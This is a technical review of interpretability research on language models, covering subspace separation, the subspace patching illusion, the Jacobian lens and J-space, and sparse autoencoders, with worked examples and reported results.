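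Saha and colleagues used the same approach to separate syntax from meaning in three language models. The meaning subspace had to bring paraphrases together, and the syntax subspace had to bring together sentences with the same grammatical template but different words. Each subspace's score is its advantage over the other at retrieving its intended matches, where 0 means no advantage and 1 means the other subspace never finds them. In GPT-2 XL, a permutation scored 0 for both syntax and meaning, a rotation scored 0.85 for syntax and 0.48 for meaning, and an invertible map scored 0.95 and 0.79. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that paraphrases often share words, so part of the meaning score may reflect vocabulary.

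These retrieval results show that the models' activations contain the two kinds of information in separable form, but not that the models use them separately. Nobody removed the syntax subspace to see whether GPT-2 XL could still handle grammar, or the content subspace to see whether Swin-Base could still recognize objects. Saha and colleagues name such tests as the next step. In the motion-and-colour networks, for example, one direction predicted the motion evidence with an $R^2$ of 0.77 and another, almost at right angles to it, predicted colour with 0.76, yet removing either changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

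It is also unclear how much the maps should be allowed to stretch activations. Most of the maps that Saha and colleagues examined for Swin-Base had moderate condition numbers, but a few reached about 10,000. A map with such a high condition number can turn a barely detectable difference between activations into a large one. They found strong separation across a wide range of condition numbers, so it doesn't depend on the extreme cases. However, a function can have its own subspace and still account for very little of the activation's variance.

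### Finding subspaces without choosing the functions

Users of this method have to decide in advance which two functions to separate. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, try to divide the whole activation space without choosing functions beforehand. Their method, *neighbour distance minimization*, starts from the idea that many features are mutually exclusive. If the previous token is "the", it can't also be "a". Like the three features at 120 degrees in a plane, such features can overlap without confusion, so a network can fit a group of them into one small subspace. Features from different groups often occur together, so putting the groups at right angles reduces interference between them.

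Suppose one group has three features in the horizontal plane and another has two along the vertical axis. Every activation is the sum of one feature from each group. Seen from directly above, the activations lie on just three lines, so each has close neighbours. Seen from the side, they mix the two groups and spread out, and the neighbours are farther away. The correct division is therefore the one with the smallest distances between neighbours. Huang and Hahn search for a rotation $R$ that minimizes

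$$\frac1N \sum_{s=1}^{S} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \min_{m \neq n} \left\lVert (Rh_n)^{(s)} - (Rh_m)^{(s)} \right\rVert,$$

where $(Rh_n)^{(s)}$ is the part of activation $n$ in subspace $s$. The objective also has an interpretation that doesn't depend on exclusive groups. Small distances between neighbours mean low entropy within each subspace, and a rotation can't change the entropy of the whole. Lowering the entropy of the parts therefore reduces the information they have in common.

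The method begins with many small subspaces of equal size. During training, it measures how much information each pair of subspaces shares and merges pairs above a threshold. In a toy network that stored two groups of 20 features in 12 dimensions, it ended with two six-dimensional subspaces, one for each group.

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Huang and Hahn turned to two tasks for which other researchers had already traced how GPT-2 small finds the answer. One is indirect-object identification. The other uses prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", for which the model should give high probability to numbers above 32. To locate the starting year, they used *subspace patching*, which here means running the model on this prompt but replacing the contents of one subspace with its contents from a prompt with the year 1701. If one subspace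 holds the starting year, patching it should make valid answers much less likely, and patching any other should have little effect.

The method divided the tenth layer's 768 dimensions into 13 subspaces. Patching one 64-dimensional subspace lowered the probability of a valid answer by 30 percentage points, and the next largest effect was 5 points. By my sum of the reported figures, this subspace contains about 4% of the variance and produces two thirds of the total effect. The two subspaces with the most variance together contain 40% of it and produce about 4% of the effect.

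Huang and Hahn summarize each test with a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every subspace has the same effect and close to 1 if only one has any. They consider anything above 0.6 satisfactory. Their method averaged 0.71 over five tests, with and without adjustments for the subspaces' size and variance. Subspaces built from clusters of SAE directions averaged 0.56, two divisions based on principal components averaged 0.38 and 0.32, and a random rotation averaged 0.21.

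The 0.71 somewhat overstates the method's performance, because Huang and Hahn chose the best of 24 settings using the same five tests. But the SAE clusters came from a similar search, and 22 of the 24 settings beat them. The choice of text matters more. When Huang and Hahn collected activations from a different set of texts, the best score fell to 0.61. The method also did poorly at isolating the name of the sentence's subject, with an unadjusted score of 0.50 compared with 0.74 for the SAE clusters.

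In two larger models, Huang and Hahn found something close to a double dissociation between recalling facts and copying from the prompt. The prompts contained a false statement, such as that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, and then asked for the field of Planck's prize. Qwen2.5-1.5B repeated the false answer about 60% of the time. Patching a 256-dimensional subspace with activations for an invented name that the model knew nothing about raised this to 100%. Patching the same subspace to disrupt copying from the prompt had no such effect, whereas a different, 64-dimensional subspace affected copying but not recall. Gemma-2-2B also had subspaces that mainly affected one or the other. Huang and Hahn caution that they don't know the mechanisms involved, so these subspaces may carry signals that help route the knowledge rather than the knowledge itself.

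### Separate tasks in shared weights

A task can have its own directions even if no weight matrix belongs to it. Yongzhong Xu's *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026) examines small transformers that learn three kinds of arithmetic modulo 97: $x+y$, $xy$ and $x^2+y^2$. The tasks share all the layers except the last, where each has its own output head. For each task, Xu found the ten directions to which its loss was most sensitive and removed them. The selectivity index was

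$$\text{SI} = \frac{\text{damage to the task} - \text{average damage to the others}}{\text{damage to the task} + \text{average damage to the others}}.$$

It was above 0.96 in all 15 combinations of model size and training penalty. Removing the directions for addition lowered accuracy on addition by 10 to 35 percentage points and accuracy on the other tasks by at most about one point.

Xu describes this as separation in activation space, but the procedure removes the directions from the model's weights. The separate output heads may also account for some of the selectivity, since changing one task's head can't affect another task. Within the shared layers, the index was between 0.65 and 0.88, which still indicates substantial separation, but less than the near-perfect headline figure.

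The shared weights were hard to compress one matrix at a time. Xu kept only the largest components of the change that training made to each matrix, as PCA does for activations. With 50 components per matrix, which captured about 88% of the squared change, accuracy was at chance. With 64, it ranged from 3% to 87% and was lowest in the models with the strongest penalty on large weights. Yet five directions taken from the path of all the weights during training recovered 93 to 99% accuracy. None of the leading directions belonged to a single task, and removing any of the first three ruined performance on all three tasks. In a companion paper, *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026), Xu reports that the tasks emerge one at a time, with multiplication always before addition. It is unknown whether any of this holds for models trained on language.

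### The subspace patching illusion

Both removal and patching assume that if changing a subspace changes the behaviour, the network normally uses that subspace for it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can fail. Their example is a network with three hidden units that simply copies its input $x$ to its output:

$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad \text{output} = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x.$$

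The third unit carries the signal. The first is *disconnected*, meaning it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is *dormant*, meaning it could affect the output but is always zero. For an input of 1, the hidden state is (1, 0, 1). We can patch this state along the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, which has no component along the third unit. Patching in the value from an input of 5 gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 5, as if the direction carried the signal. This happens because the patch transfers variation from the disconnected unit to the dormant unit, which then changes the output.

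Removing the component along this direction is misleading in the same way. It turns $(x, 0, x)$ into $(x/2, -x/2, x)$, for which the output is 0, so a researcher would conclude that the direction was essential to the function.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. In indirect-object identification, the model needs to keep track of which name came first. They trained a direction in the hidden neurons of one MLP so that patching it would reverse this information, then measured how much the patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name, where 100% would eliminate the preference. Patching the direction reduced the preference by 47%, but patching the entire MLP increased it by 8%. At least three quarters of the dimensions in this MLP's hidden layer are disconnected from its output, because the next matrix maps 3,072 numbers to 768. When they removed the disconnected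 part of the direction, the reduction fell to 13.5%. In contrast, a direction in the residual stream reduced the preference by 141%, and still by 128% after the same correction.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to both the word "illusion" and the test. They apply the test to the third unit of the toy network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with the remainder raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the correct direction would fail the test.

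This calculation depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length of 0.45. Makelov and colleagues instead patch along the subspace that the remainder spans, which is equivalent to rescaling it to length 1. The output is then 5, and the third unit passes the test. But the misleading direction passes too, because a network with one output has only one connected direction, and every remainder lies along it. We therefore can't use the toy network to tell whether the test works.

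The reply's objections to the GPT-2 experiment are stronger. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues count as finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues answer that several components often contribute to one decision, so a consistent shift of nearly 50% matters even if it rarely changes the answer by itself. The two groups largely agree on where the information is. Wu and colleagues also found it in the residual stream after the ninth layer, where patching one direction produced the intended answer 70% of the time, and found almost none in the MLP. Geiger later co-authored the conference version (Makelov, Lange et al., 2024), which kept the term "illusion".

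This problem threatens Saha and colleagues' evidence for separate subspaces more than Huang and Hahn's. Saha and colleagues used random maps and shuffled answers as controls, which show that not every map produces a dissociation but don't rule out a contribution from dormant directions. Huang and Hahn choose subspaces for their independence rather than their effect on the output, and a division that mixed disconnected and dormant directions would leave the subspaces strongly dependent on each other. They also patch only the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider the problem less likely.

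### What the selective subspaces leave out

Two subspaces can pass the test of double dissociation even if both functions also need the rest of the activation. When Saha and colleagues removed the residual subspace from the motion-and-colour networks, accuracy fell from 87% to 72% on both tasks. They conclude that the residual contains information that the tasks share or that duplicates what is in the selective subspaces. The residual can also contain information that the map was not trained to separate. When they trained a map to separate an image's content from its category, without reference to style, they could retrieve images of the same style more accurately using the residual than using either other subspace. The meaning subspace of a language model predicted activity in the brain's language areas better than the syntax subspace did, but the complete activations predicted it best.

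In Xu's arithmetic models, removing a task's ten directions left most of its accuracy intact, so those directions were only part of what the task needed. The MLP in GPT-2 small, by contrast, has disconnected dimensions whose variation across prompts never reaches the rest of the model. An accurate reconstruction of the hidden neurons would still have to reproduce that variation.

Huang and Hahn's method leaves nothing out, because its subspaces together fill the whole space and a rotation loses no information. Describing every subspace is harder. Of the 11 subspaces in GPT-2 small's fifth layer, one tracks the previous token, one the position in the text, one the topic and one whether a token has appeared before. Five hold overlapping information about the last few tokens, and Huang and Hahn could not work out what the other two represent. In the tenth layer, four of the 13 had no clear meaning.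 Subspaces that are hard to interpret can still matter. One subspace in the ninth layer has just 32 dimensions, and its activations nearly all point the same way and differ mainly in length, much like those in one of the two unexplained subspaces in the fifth. When Huang and Hahn tested where the model stores the position of the sentence's subject, this subspace had by far the largest effect of any in its layer.

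## How much of an activation do its verbalizable directions account for?

Huang and Hahn's subspaces came without labels, and some never had a clear interpretation. The *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, starts with the labels, which are the tokens in a language model's vocabulary. For each token, it finds the direction that makes the model more likely to say that token. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) and tested it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The title refers to a theory of consciousness that inspired the work, but the measurements don't depend on it. Gurnee and colleagues estimate that a sparse combination of these directions accounts for less than a tenth of an activation's variance. Yet changing that small part often changes what the model reports and the answers it reaches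 by several steps of reasoning.

### From the logit lens to the J-lens

The J-lens refines an older method, the *logit lens*. The unembedding matrix $W_U$ normally turns the final activation into token scores. The logit lens applies $W_U$ to an activation from an earlier layer instead, as if the layers in between did nothing. This works fairly well near the end of the network, but earlier layers may represent the same concept along a different direction.

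To correct for this, one needs to know what the remaining layers do to each direction. Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the activation after layer $\ell$ at token position $t$, and add a small vector $\delta$ to it. At every position $t'$ from $t$ onward, the final activation changes by approximately

$$\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\,\delta .$$

The matrix in front of $\delta$ is the *Jacobian*, $D_{t,t'}$. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which the $i$th number in the final activation changes with the $j$th number in the earlier one. Attention can carry the change forward to later positions, so we include those too, and the Jacobian also covers effects on what the model might output there.

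This matrix is different for every prompt. A representation of France may push the model toward "Paris" when the question is about capitals and toward "euro" when it is about money. Gurnee and colleagues want only the general tendency to say "France", so they average over positions and prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\big[D_{t,t'}\big], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

They used 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each, similar to the text in the model's training data. (For Sonnet 4.5 they stopped at the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes made the results noisier.) The final step is to apply the unembedding as usual:

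$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big),$$

where norm is the model's own rescaling and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is the J-lens vector for one token at that layer. Apart from the rescaling, a token's score is the inner product of its vector with the activation.

Suppose the residual stream at some layer holds two numbers, the later layers swap them on average, and the unembedding uses the first number as the score for "spider". The J-lens vector for "spider" at that layer is then (0, 1). For the activation (0, 3), the logit lens gives "spider" a score of 0 and the J-lens gives it 3.

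The *tuned lens*, another successor to the logit lens, also uses one linear map per layer, but each map is trained to match the model's final predictions. On a prompt whose answer was "red", the J-lens ranked "color" first in earlier layers, then "Mars", then "red". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the way through the network onward. Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, explains the difference in an invited commentary that Anthropic published in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). A trained map learns what the final layer usually contains when an earlier layer represents a concept such as basketball, including everything the model later computes from that concept. The Jacobian measures the effect of a tiny increase in the concept's representation,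 which is too small to set off that further computation.

The J-lens was the worst of the three methods at predicting the next token, but on all six sets of prompts that Gurnee and colleagues tried, it was the best at finding known intermediate steps. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two of them. A J-lens averaged over as few as ten prompts still beat both other methods.

### Splitting an activation in two

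Since unrestricted combinations of J-lens vectors could rebuild any activation, the J-space depends on a limit, $k$, on how many of them one may use. It consists of all points of the form

$$\sum_{i\in S} a_i v_i, \qquad a_i \ge 0,\quad |S| \le k,$$

where $v_i$ is the J-lens vector for token $i$ and $S$ is any set of at most $k$ tokens. Gurnee and colleagues usually set $k$ to 25 or less. The point in the J-space nearest to an activation is its *J-space component*, and the difference between the two is the remainder.

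Finding the nearest point exactly would require trying every possible set of tokens. *Gradient pursuit* approximates it by adding one vector at a time. It selects the J-lens vector most closely aligned with the activation, adjusts its coefficient to reduce the squared error, and subtracts the scaled vector from the activation. It then selects the vector most closely aligned with the remainder and readjusts the coefficients of all the vectors selected so far. It repeats this until it has $k$ vectors. Because J-lens vectors overlap, the procedure sometimes selects a vector similar to the right one instead. In one arithmetic problem, it selected "26" and "29" at layers where the model was still computing 21.

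### The size of the J-space component

To estimate how many J-lens vectors are active at once, Gurnee and colleagues kept adding vectors until the next one improved the reconstruction no more than a random direction would. In the first third of the network, they reached that point almost immediately. From about 38% to 92% of the way through the network, the median was about 25 vectors. Together, the selected vectors never explained more than 10% of the variance beyond what an equal number of random directions explained.

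That percentage could be low partly because a few directions with enormous variance dominate the total, as Delisle and Tan found in ten other models. A second measurement is less affected by this problem. For each of many concepts, Gurnee's team recorded the activation just before the model responded to "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts, which removes whatever all the concepts share. With $k = 16$, the J-space component of the resulting *concept vector* contained a median of only 6 to 7% of its variance. Variance is squared length, so the component is about a quarter as long as the whole vector, and the remainder, which is at right angles to the component, is about 97% as long as the whole vector.

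Twenty-five active J-lens vectors may represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read so far were among the top 25 J-lens tokens in at least one layer, and only one or two were in the top 25 at any single layer. When the words all belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly the whole list of 80 appeared by the time the model had read the first few, including words it had yet to read. The J-lens vectors apparently represented the category through its members. Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who wrote another of the commentaries, also suspect that many of the 25 are different facets of a single object or scene.

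Much of the remainder seems to be information that is needed to process text but rarely worth mentioning. The team found that, excluding directions that mainly trigger the next word, at most about 15% of the directions in an SAE's dictionary aligned closely with a few J-lens vectors. Directions that aligned little included one for the first digit of a page range in a citation and one for section headings in academic papers.

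The remainder can also contain a property with an obvious name, such as tense. Even after the team removed the J-space component of a linear readout of tense, a past-tense sentence moved the readout by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking. Telling the model to imagine a past-tense sentence raised "past" in the ranking but hardly moved the readout. A list of J-lens tokens can therefore omit a property of the text that the model represents clearly.

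### Swapping one concept for another

To test what the J-space component does, Gurnee and colleagues exchange concepts within an activation. Let $V$ be the matrix whose two columns are the J-lens vectors for, say, "soccer" and "rugby". They find the activation's coordinates along these vectors, $c = V^\dagger h$ (where $V^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$), and replace $h$ with

$$h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c),$$

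where $\sigma$ exchanges the two coordinates. If the activation had 3 units of "soccer" and none of "rugby", it now has 3 of "rugby" and none of "soccer". Everything at right angles to the two vectors stays the same.

In one experiment, researchers told the model to think of an item in a category, such as sports, and then name it. They changed the activation to swap the model's choice for an item outside its ten most likely answers, and the new item entered the top five on 88% of trials. They then split the two items' concept vectors into J-space components and remainders and swapped along each part separately, giving every change to the activation the same length. Swapping the J-space components brought the new item into the top five on 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainders.

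Because of the rescaling, these percentages compare the two parts per unit of length. In the original concept vector, the remainder is nearly four times as long as the J-space component. The test therefore shows that the J-space directions are unusually effective, but it doesn't measure how much each part contributes at its original length.

A harder test is whether the model also uses J-lens vectors for intermediate steps it doesn't write out. The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" requires the model to identify a spider before it can answer 8. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 such two-step questions, swapping the intermediate concept produced the corresponding new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

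The team also represented each intermediate concept without the J-lens, by averaging activations from other prompts that implied it. With $k = 25$, the J-space component contained about 10 to 15% of the variance of these averages. The table compares the results of swapping each part on 90 two-step questions with those of the naming experiment.

| What was swapped | Naming: new item in top five | Two-step questions: answer changes to match |
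|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with J-lens coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

In the last row, the team swapped the remainder but held the relevant J-lens coordinates at their original values in every later layer. This removed most of the remainder's effect. Without that constraint, later layers apparently used the remainder to rebuild the new concept in J-space, and the answer followed from the rebuilt concept. Even so, 28% is a substantial effect for the part of the representation that supposedly does not drive the reasoning.

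A single swap can also change the answers to several questions. Replacing "France" with "China" made the model give Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language, Asia as the continent and the yuan as the currency. *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, points out that if the model had kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, one swap would have changed at most one answer.

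In 192 swaps involving countries, months, animals and number words, the new answer ranked first 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. Country swaps succeeded most often, 42 times out of 48, and number swaps never did at normal strength. Swaps tended to fail where the original concept aligned only weakly with its J-lens vector. The model may process small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them along directions that don't match the vectors for the number words.

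### What survives without it

Some tasks don't depend on the J-space, even though they use the same information as tasks that do. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a passage in Spanish followed by a question, and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space at the question's tokens. The model said French when asked to name the language, and it changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model may have picked up the language again from the passage itself, which they left unaltered.

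A similar experiment with line lengths avoids this problem. To continue a text with lines of a fixed width, the model has to track how many characters each line contains. No number words appeared in the J-lens during this task, and changing every J-lens count in the forties to one in the sixties, at all positions, did not affect where the model broke the line. When the model was asked how long the line was, numbers appeared in the J-lens, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65.

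For a broader test, the team removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token position over a range of layers. They left in any token that was among the model's ten most likely outputs, so that the test would affect its reasoning more than its choice of words. They tried this on fourteen tasks:

| Effect of the ablation on Sonnet 4.5 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Little or none, even over the widest range of layers | multiple-choice knowledge questions, odd-one-out, extracting an answer from a passage, classifying sentiment, judging whether a sentence is grammatical |
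| Scores well below those of unaltered Haiku 4.5 | two-step questions, trivia, analogies, decoding a Caesar cipher, translation, summarization, writing sonnets |
| Much larger when the model answers directly than when it writes out its steps | school mathematics problems (counted as two tasks) |

Accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Writing out the steps of a mathematics problem presumably helps because the model can then read the intermediate results in the text.

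Anthropic overstates this when it describes it as "deleting the J-space entirely", because the procedure removes ten of roughly 25 vectors and exempts likely outputs. The summary also lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that don't need the J-space, but trivia is one of the tasks that failed. The tasks the model could still do all involve choosing among options or finding something already in the text, while those it failed require it to produce its own answer. The exemption for likely outputs may contribute to this, because it protects a one-token answer such as "B" but not the later words of a longer answer. It can't be the whole explanation, because the model also failed the two-step questions, which have short answers.

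The ablation harms reasoning more than classification, but this may be because reasoning is more fragile. None of these experiments shows the other half of a double dissociation, in which removing something outside the J-space harms classification but spares reasoning. The swaps are better evidence of specialization, because fragility can explain a wrong answer but not why that answer is Victor Hugo.

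### Why a small component can have large effects

A small component can still matter if later layers respond to it strongly. Gurnee and colleagues scaled individual directions to equal length, fed each into the next layer's MLP, and compared the length of the output with the typical length for a random direction. In the middle layers, J-lens vectors produced outputs up to about ten times as long. The directions that individual neurons write to the residual stream produced no more output than random ones.

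If an MLP amplified a concept vector's remainder no more than it amplifies a random direction, the J-space component would produce about two and a half times as much output as the remainder, despite being a quarter of the vector's length. This estimate is rough because an MLP is nonlinear and responds differently to a direction in isolation than to the same direction within a full activation.

Some attention heads, the separate units of an attention module, also copy J-lens vectors from one token position to another with unusual strength and accuracy. No comparable set of heads copied a randomly rotated version of the vectors that preserved all the angles between them. Disabling the top 1% of these heads left 67% of the 25 leading J-lens tokens in place at the most affected layers, while disabling randomly chosen heads left 86%. The model's top prediction changed at only 5% of positions.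 But when the team added a J-lens vector to the activations and asked the model what thought it had detected, disabling the top heads reduced correct reports from 54% to 9%.

### Is it a space at all?

Adding two points in the J-space can give a point outside it. So despite its name, the J-space is not generally a subspace, and it does not split the residual stream into one section for things the model can put into words and another for everything else. For example, if three J-lens vectors lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and $k = 1$, the J-space is three half-lines from the origin. The sum of any two of the vectors lies between their half-lines, outside the J-space. With $k = 2$, the J-space is the entire plane, and no activation in the plane has a remainder.

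The real J-lens vectors span most of the residual stream in the middle layers, so no projection could separate a verbalizable part from the rest. Any statement about how much lies inside the J-space also depends on $k$. Gurnee and colleagues accept this and define the J-space by how closely it approximates the activations that occur in practice. If $d_F(x)$ is the distance from an activation $x$ to the nearest point of a set $F$, they define the distance between two candidate sets as

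$$\Delta(F, G) = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_x\big[(d_F(x)-d_G(x))^2\big]}.$$

By this measure, two sets of entirely different vectors are close if they leave remainders of nearly the same length. This makes the J-space a well-defined object that can be compared with alternatives, though not a separate channel in the network. The choice of about 25 vectors is not entirely arbitrary, since further J-lens vectors stop outperforming random directions at roughly that number.

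### How much follows from the way the lens is built?

J-lens vectors are by definition the directions that most increase the model's tendency to say particular tokens, so it is unsurprising that swapping them changes what the model says, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. The 5% success rate for remainders is also partly a result of how the activation is split, because the split has already removed the 16 vectors that best match the concept, which are likely to include the one for its name. In the third commentary, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues extend the point to the MLPs and attention heads, arguing that a method that selects directions for their influence on the output should be expected to find ones with large effects inside the network as well.

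The results on two-step questions answer part of this objection. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changes the model's answer to "6", which the definition of the J-lens doesn't guarantee. This could still happen if the vector for "ant" were merely similar to the vector for "6", but then swapping the animals and swapping the numbers should take effect at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. The line-length result is also hard to derive from the definition, because the model was using a count that it could have reported, yet the J-lens showed no trace of it. Butlin's group agrees that nobody could have predicted the whole pattern from how the lens works, but doubts that the vectors belong to one mechanism rather than being influential for separate reasons.

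Nanda suggests why the directions a model uses to say words might also be used for reasoning. When a model processes "Michael Jordan", it retrieves facts such as basketball and Chicago before it is clear which of them will be needed. Many later computations may use "basketball", so it is efficient to represent it in the same direction every time. One of those computations is saying the word, so a lens built from the output will tend to find the shared direction. This efficiency argument would not apply to a concept that only one later computation uses.

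### Concepts without a token of their own

The J-lens can only identify concepts that are single tokens. It shows "blackmail" as the fragment "black", and "photosynthesis" as "phot". A list of tokens also doesn't show how they relate, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could appear together without indicating that the spider has the legs.

There is also evidence that the model's own directions differ from the J-lens vectors even where the vocabulary is adequate. In the earlier middle layers, MLPs amplified the 1% of SAE directions most sharply aligned with J-lens tokens more than they amplified the J-lens vectors. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that those SAE directions may be closer to the ones the model uses. A tokenizer has separate entries for "dog", "DOG" and the French "chien", as Butlin and colleagues note, but the model may have one direction for all three and another for sheepdogs.

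Gurnee and colleagues propose two extensions. The *template lens* covers about 12,700 common words of any length. For each word $w$, Claude writes short passages that stop just before the word would naturally appear. The vector for that word is

$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu),$$

where $\mu_w$ is the average activation at the end of those passages, $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance over all passages, and $\lambda$ is a small constant. The inverse covariance gives less weight to directions that vary a great deal in any case. Swapping the template vector for "Tchaikovsky" with that for "Beethoven" changed the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German, which swapping the vectors for the first token of each name could not do. The template lens worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens, while the J-lens got much worse as words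 grew longer. But like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes jumps ahead to the answer.

The *oracle lens* does not need a fixed list. One model learns to convert any phrase into a template vector. That model is then frozen, and a second model learns by reinforcement learning to propose phrases whose vectors can be combined, with non-negative weights, to reconstruct as much of the activation as possible. For the email in which a character learns of an affair, the lens produced "personal leverage over him". Its phrases explained 31% of the variance on average in Haiku 4.5. This can't be compared directly with the 10% for J-lens vectors, because the team first rescaled the activations so that every direction had equal variance. Still, the result suggests that a much larger share can be expressed in words if the words can form phrases.

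### Replication and the J++ lens

Nanda and two students, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, had advance access to the paper and used 25 prompts to build a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. Swapping concepts before the model named them had a weak but positive effect. The lens found intermediate concepts in translation-like tasks and in text with typos, and swaps confirmed their effect in the translation-like tasks. The tests on planned rhymes and arithmetic failed. On two-step questions, swapping the intermediate concept changed answers, but swapping in the new answer directly always worked better. Nanda suspects that these questions were too easy, with pairs such as France and Paris whose vectors are already closely related, and that the other failures came from errors in the replication or a weaker model.

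Nanda considers the core claims replicated. However, the Qwen results are much weaker evidence than the Claude results that J-lens vectors carry the intermediate steps of reasoning. In Qwen, swapping the intermediate step may simply insert the answer directly, an explanation that failed for Sonnet 4.5.

The replication also found something that the Claude experiments could not have, because Qwen's vocabulary contains many Chinese tokens that each encode a whole phrase. Tokens meaning "what does it mean" and "this sentence" ranked highly after ambiguous text, such as a line that might be prose or poetry. Subtracting these tokens' directions made the model less likely to recognize puns and rhymes, though simply removing them had little effect. What a J-lens can reveal therefore depends partly on which phrases the tokenizer stores as single tokens.

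Some of the noise comes from the averaging, which weights every token position equally even though some have very erratic Jacobians. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, address this with the J++ lens, released in October. They sort each layer's activations into clusters, compute a Jacobian for each cluster, and combine these using learned weights, which in practice mostly discard the clusters that give poor readouts. They also change how the backward pass assigns influence, following another variant called the R-lens, and filter out spurious tokens. The result is still one matrix per layer, so it can replace $J_\ell$ directly. In their preliminary tests, the J++ lens found the intermediate steps of reasoning more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens. The estimates of 10% of an activation and 6 to 7% of a concept vector come from the original lens, and vectors that match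 the model's own directions more closely could raise both.

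## What do sparse autoencoders capture, and what is in the error?

The J-lens starts with labels and finds a matching direction for each. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions from the activations alone, and researchers then try to work out what each direction represents. It is usually trained only to rebuild each activation from a few of these directions, without reference to words or the model's output. It recovers far more of the activation than a sparse combination of J-lens vectors does. But the part it misses still affects what the network computes, and a larger dictionary recovers only some of it.

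### How an SAE works

An SAE consists of an encoder, which turns the activation $h$ into a code $z$, and a decoder, which turns the code back into an activation:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder subtracts a constant vector $b_{\text{dec}}$, computes one score for each latent, and applies a function $\sigma$ that sets most of the scores to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining score by its latent's dictionary direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, then sums the results and adds $b_{\text{dec}}$ back. Training adjusts all the weights to reduce the squared error $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2$ over millions of activations.

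Suppose the dictionary for the activation (3, 1) from earlier contains the two axes and $d = (3,1)/\sqrt{10}$, and the constants are zero. If the encoder projects the activation onto each direction, the scores are 3, 1 and 3.16. A plain ReLU keeps all three, and the decoder returns (6, 2), because the two axes already reconstruct the whole activation and $d$ adds it a second time. Keeping only the largest score gives (3, 1) exactly, but keeping the two largest gives (6, 1). So an SAE needs both a rule that keeps most latents at zero and encoder weights that allow for the overlap between directions.

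Early SAEs for language models combined a ReLU with an *L1 penalty*, which adds $\lambda$ times the sum of the latents to the squared error. The codes (3, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 3.16) both rebuild the example perfectly, but the penalty is $4\lambda$ for the first and $3.16\lambda$ for the second, so training favours the second. The penalty also makes latents too small. With $\lambda = 1$, the loss for using $d$ alone with a latent of $z$ is $(3.16 - z)^2 + z$, which is lowest at $z = 2.66$, 16% below the correct value.

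*TopK* SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the $k$ largest scores for each activation, which fixes L0 at $k$. *BatchTopK* instead keeps the $nk$ largest scores across a batch of $n$ activations, so a complicated activation can use more than $k$ latents and a simple one fewer. After training, it uses a fixed threshold instead of comparing scores across activations.

*JumpReLU* SAEs learn a separate threshold for each latent. A score above the threshold passes through unchanged, and a score below it becomes zero. The loss penalizes the number of active latents directly. That number changes in jumps as a threshold moves, so ordinary gradient descent can't adjust the thresholds, and training uses an approximate gradient.

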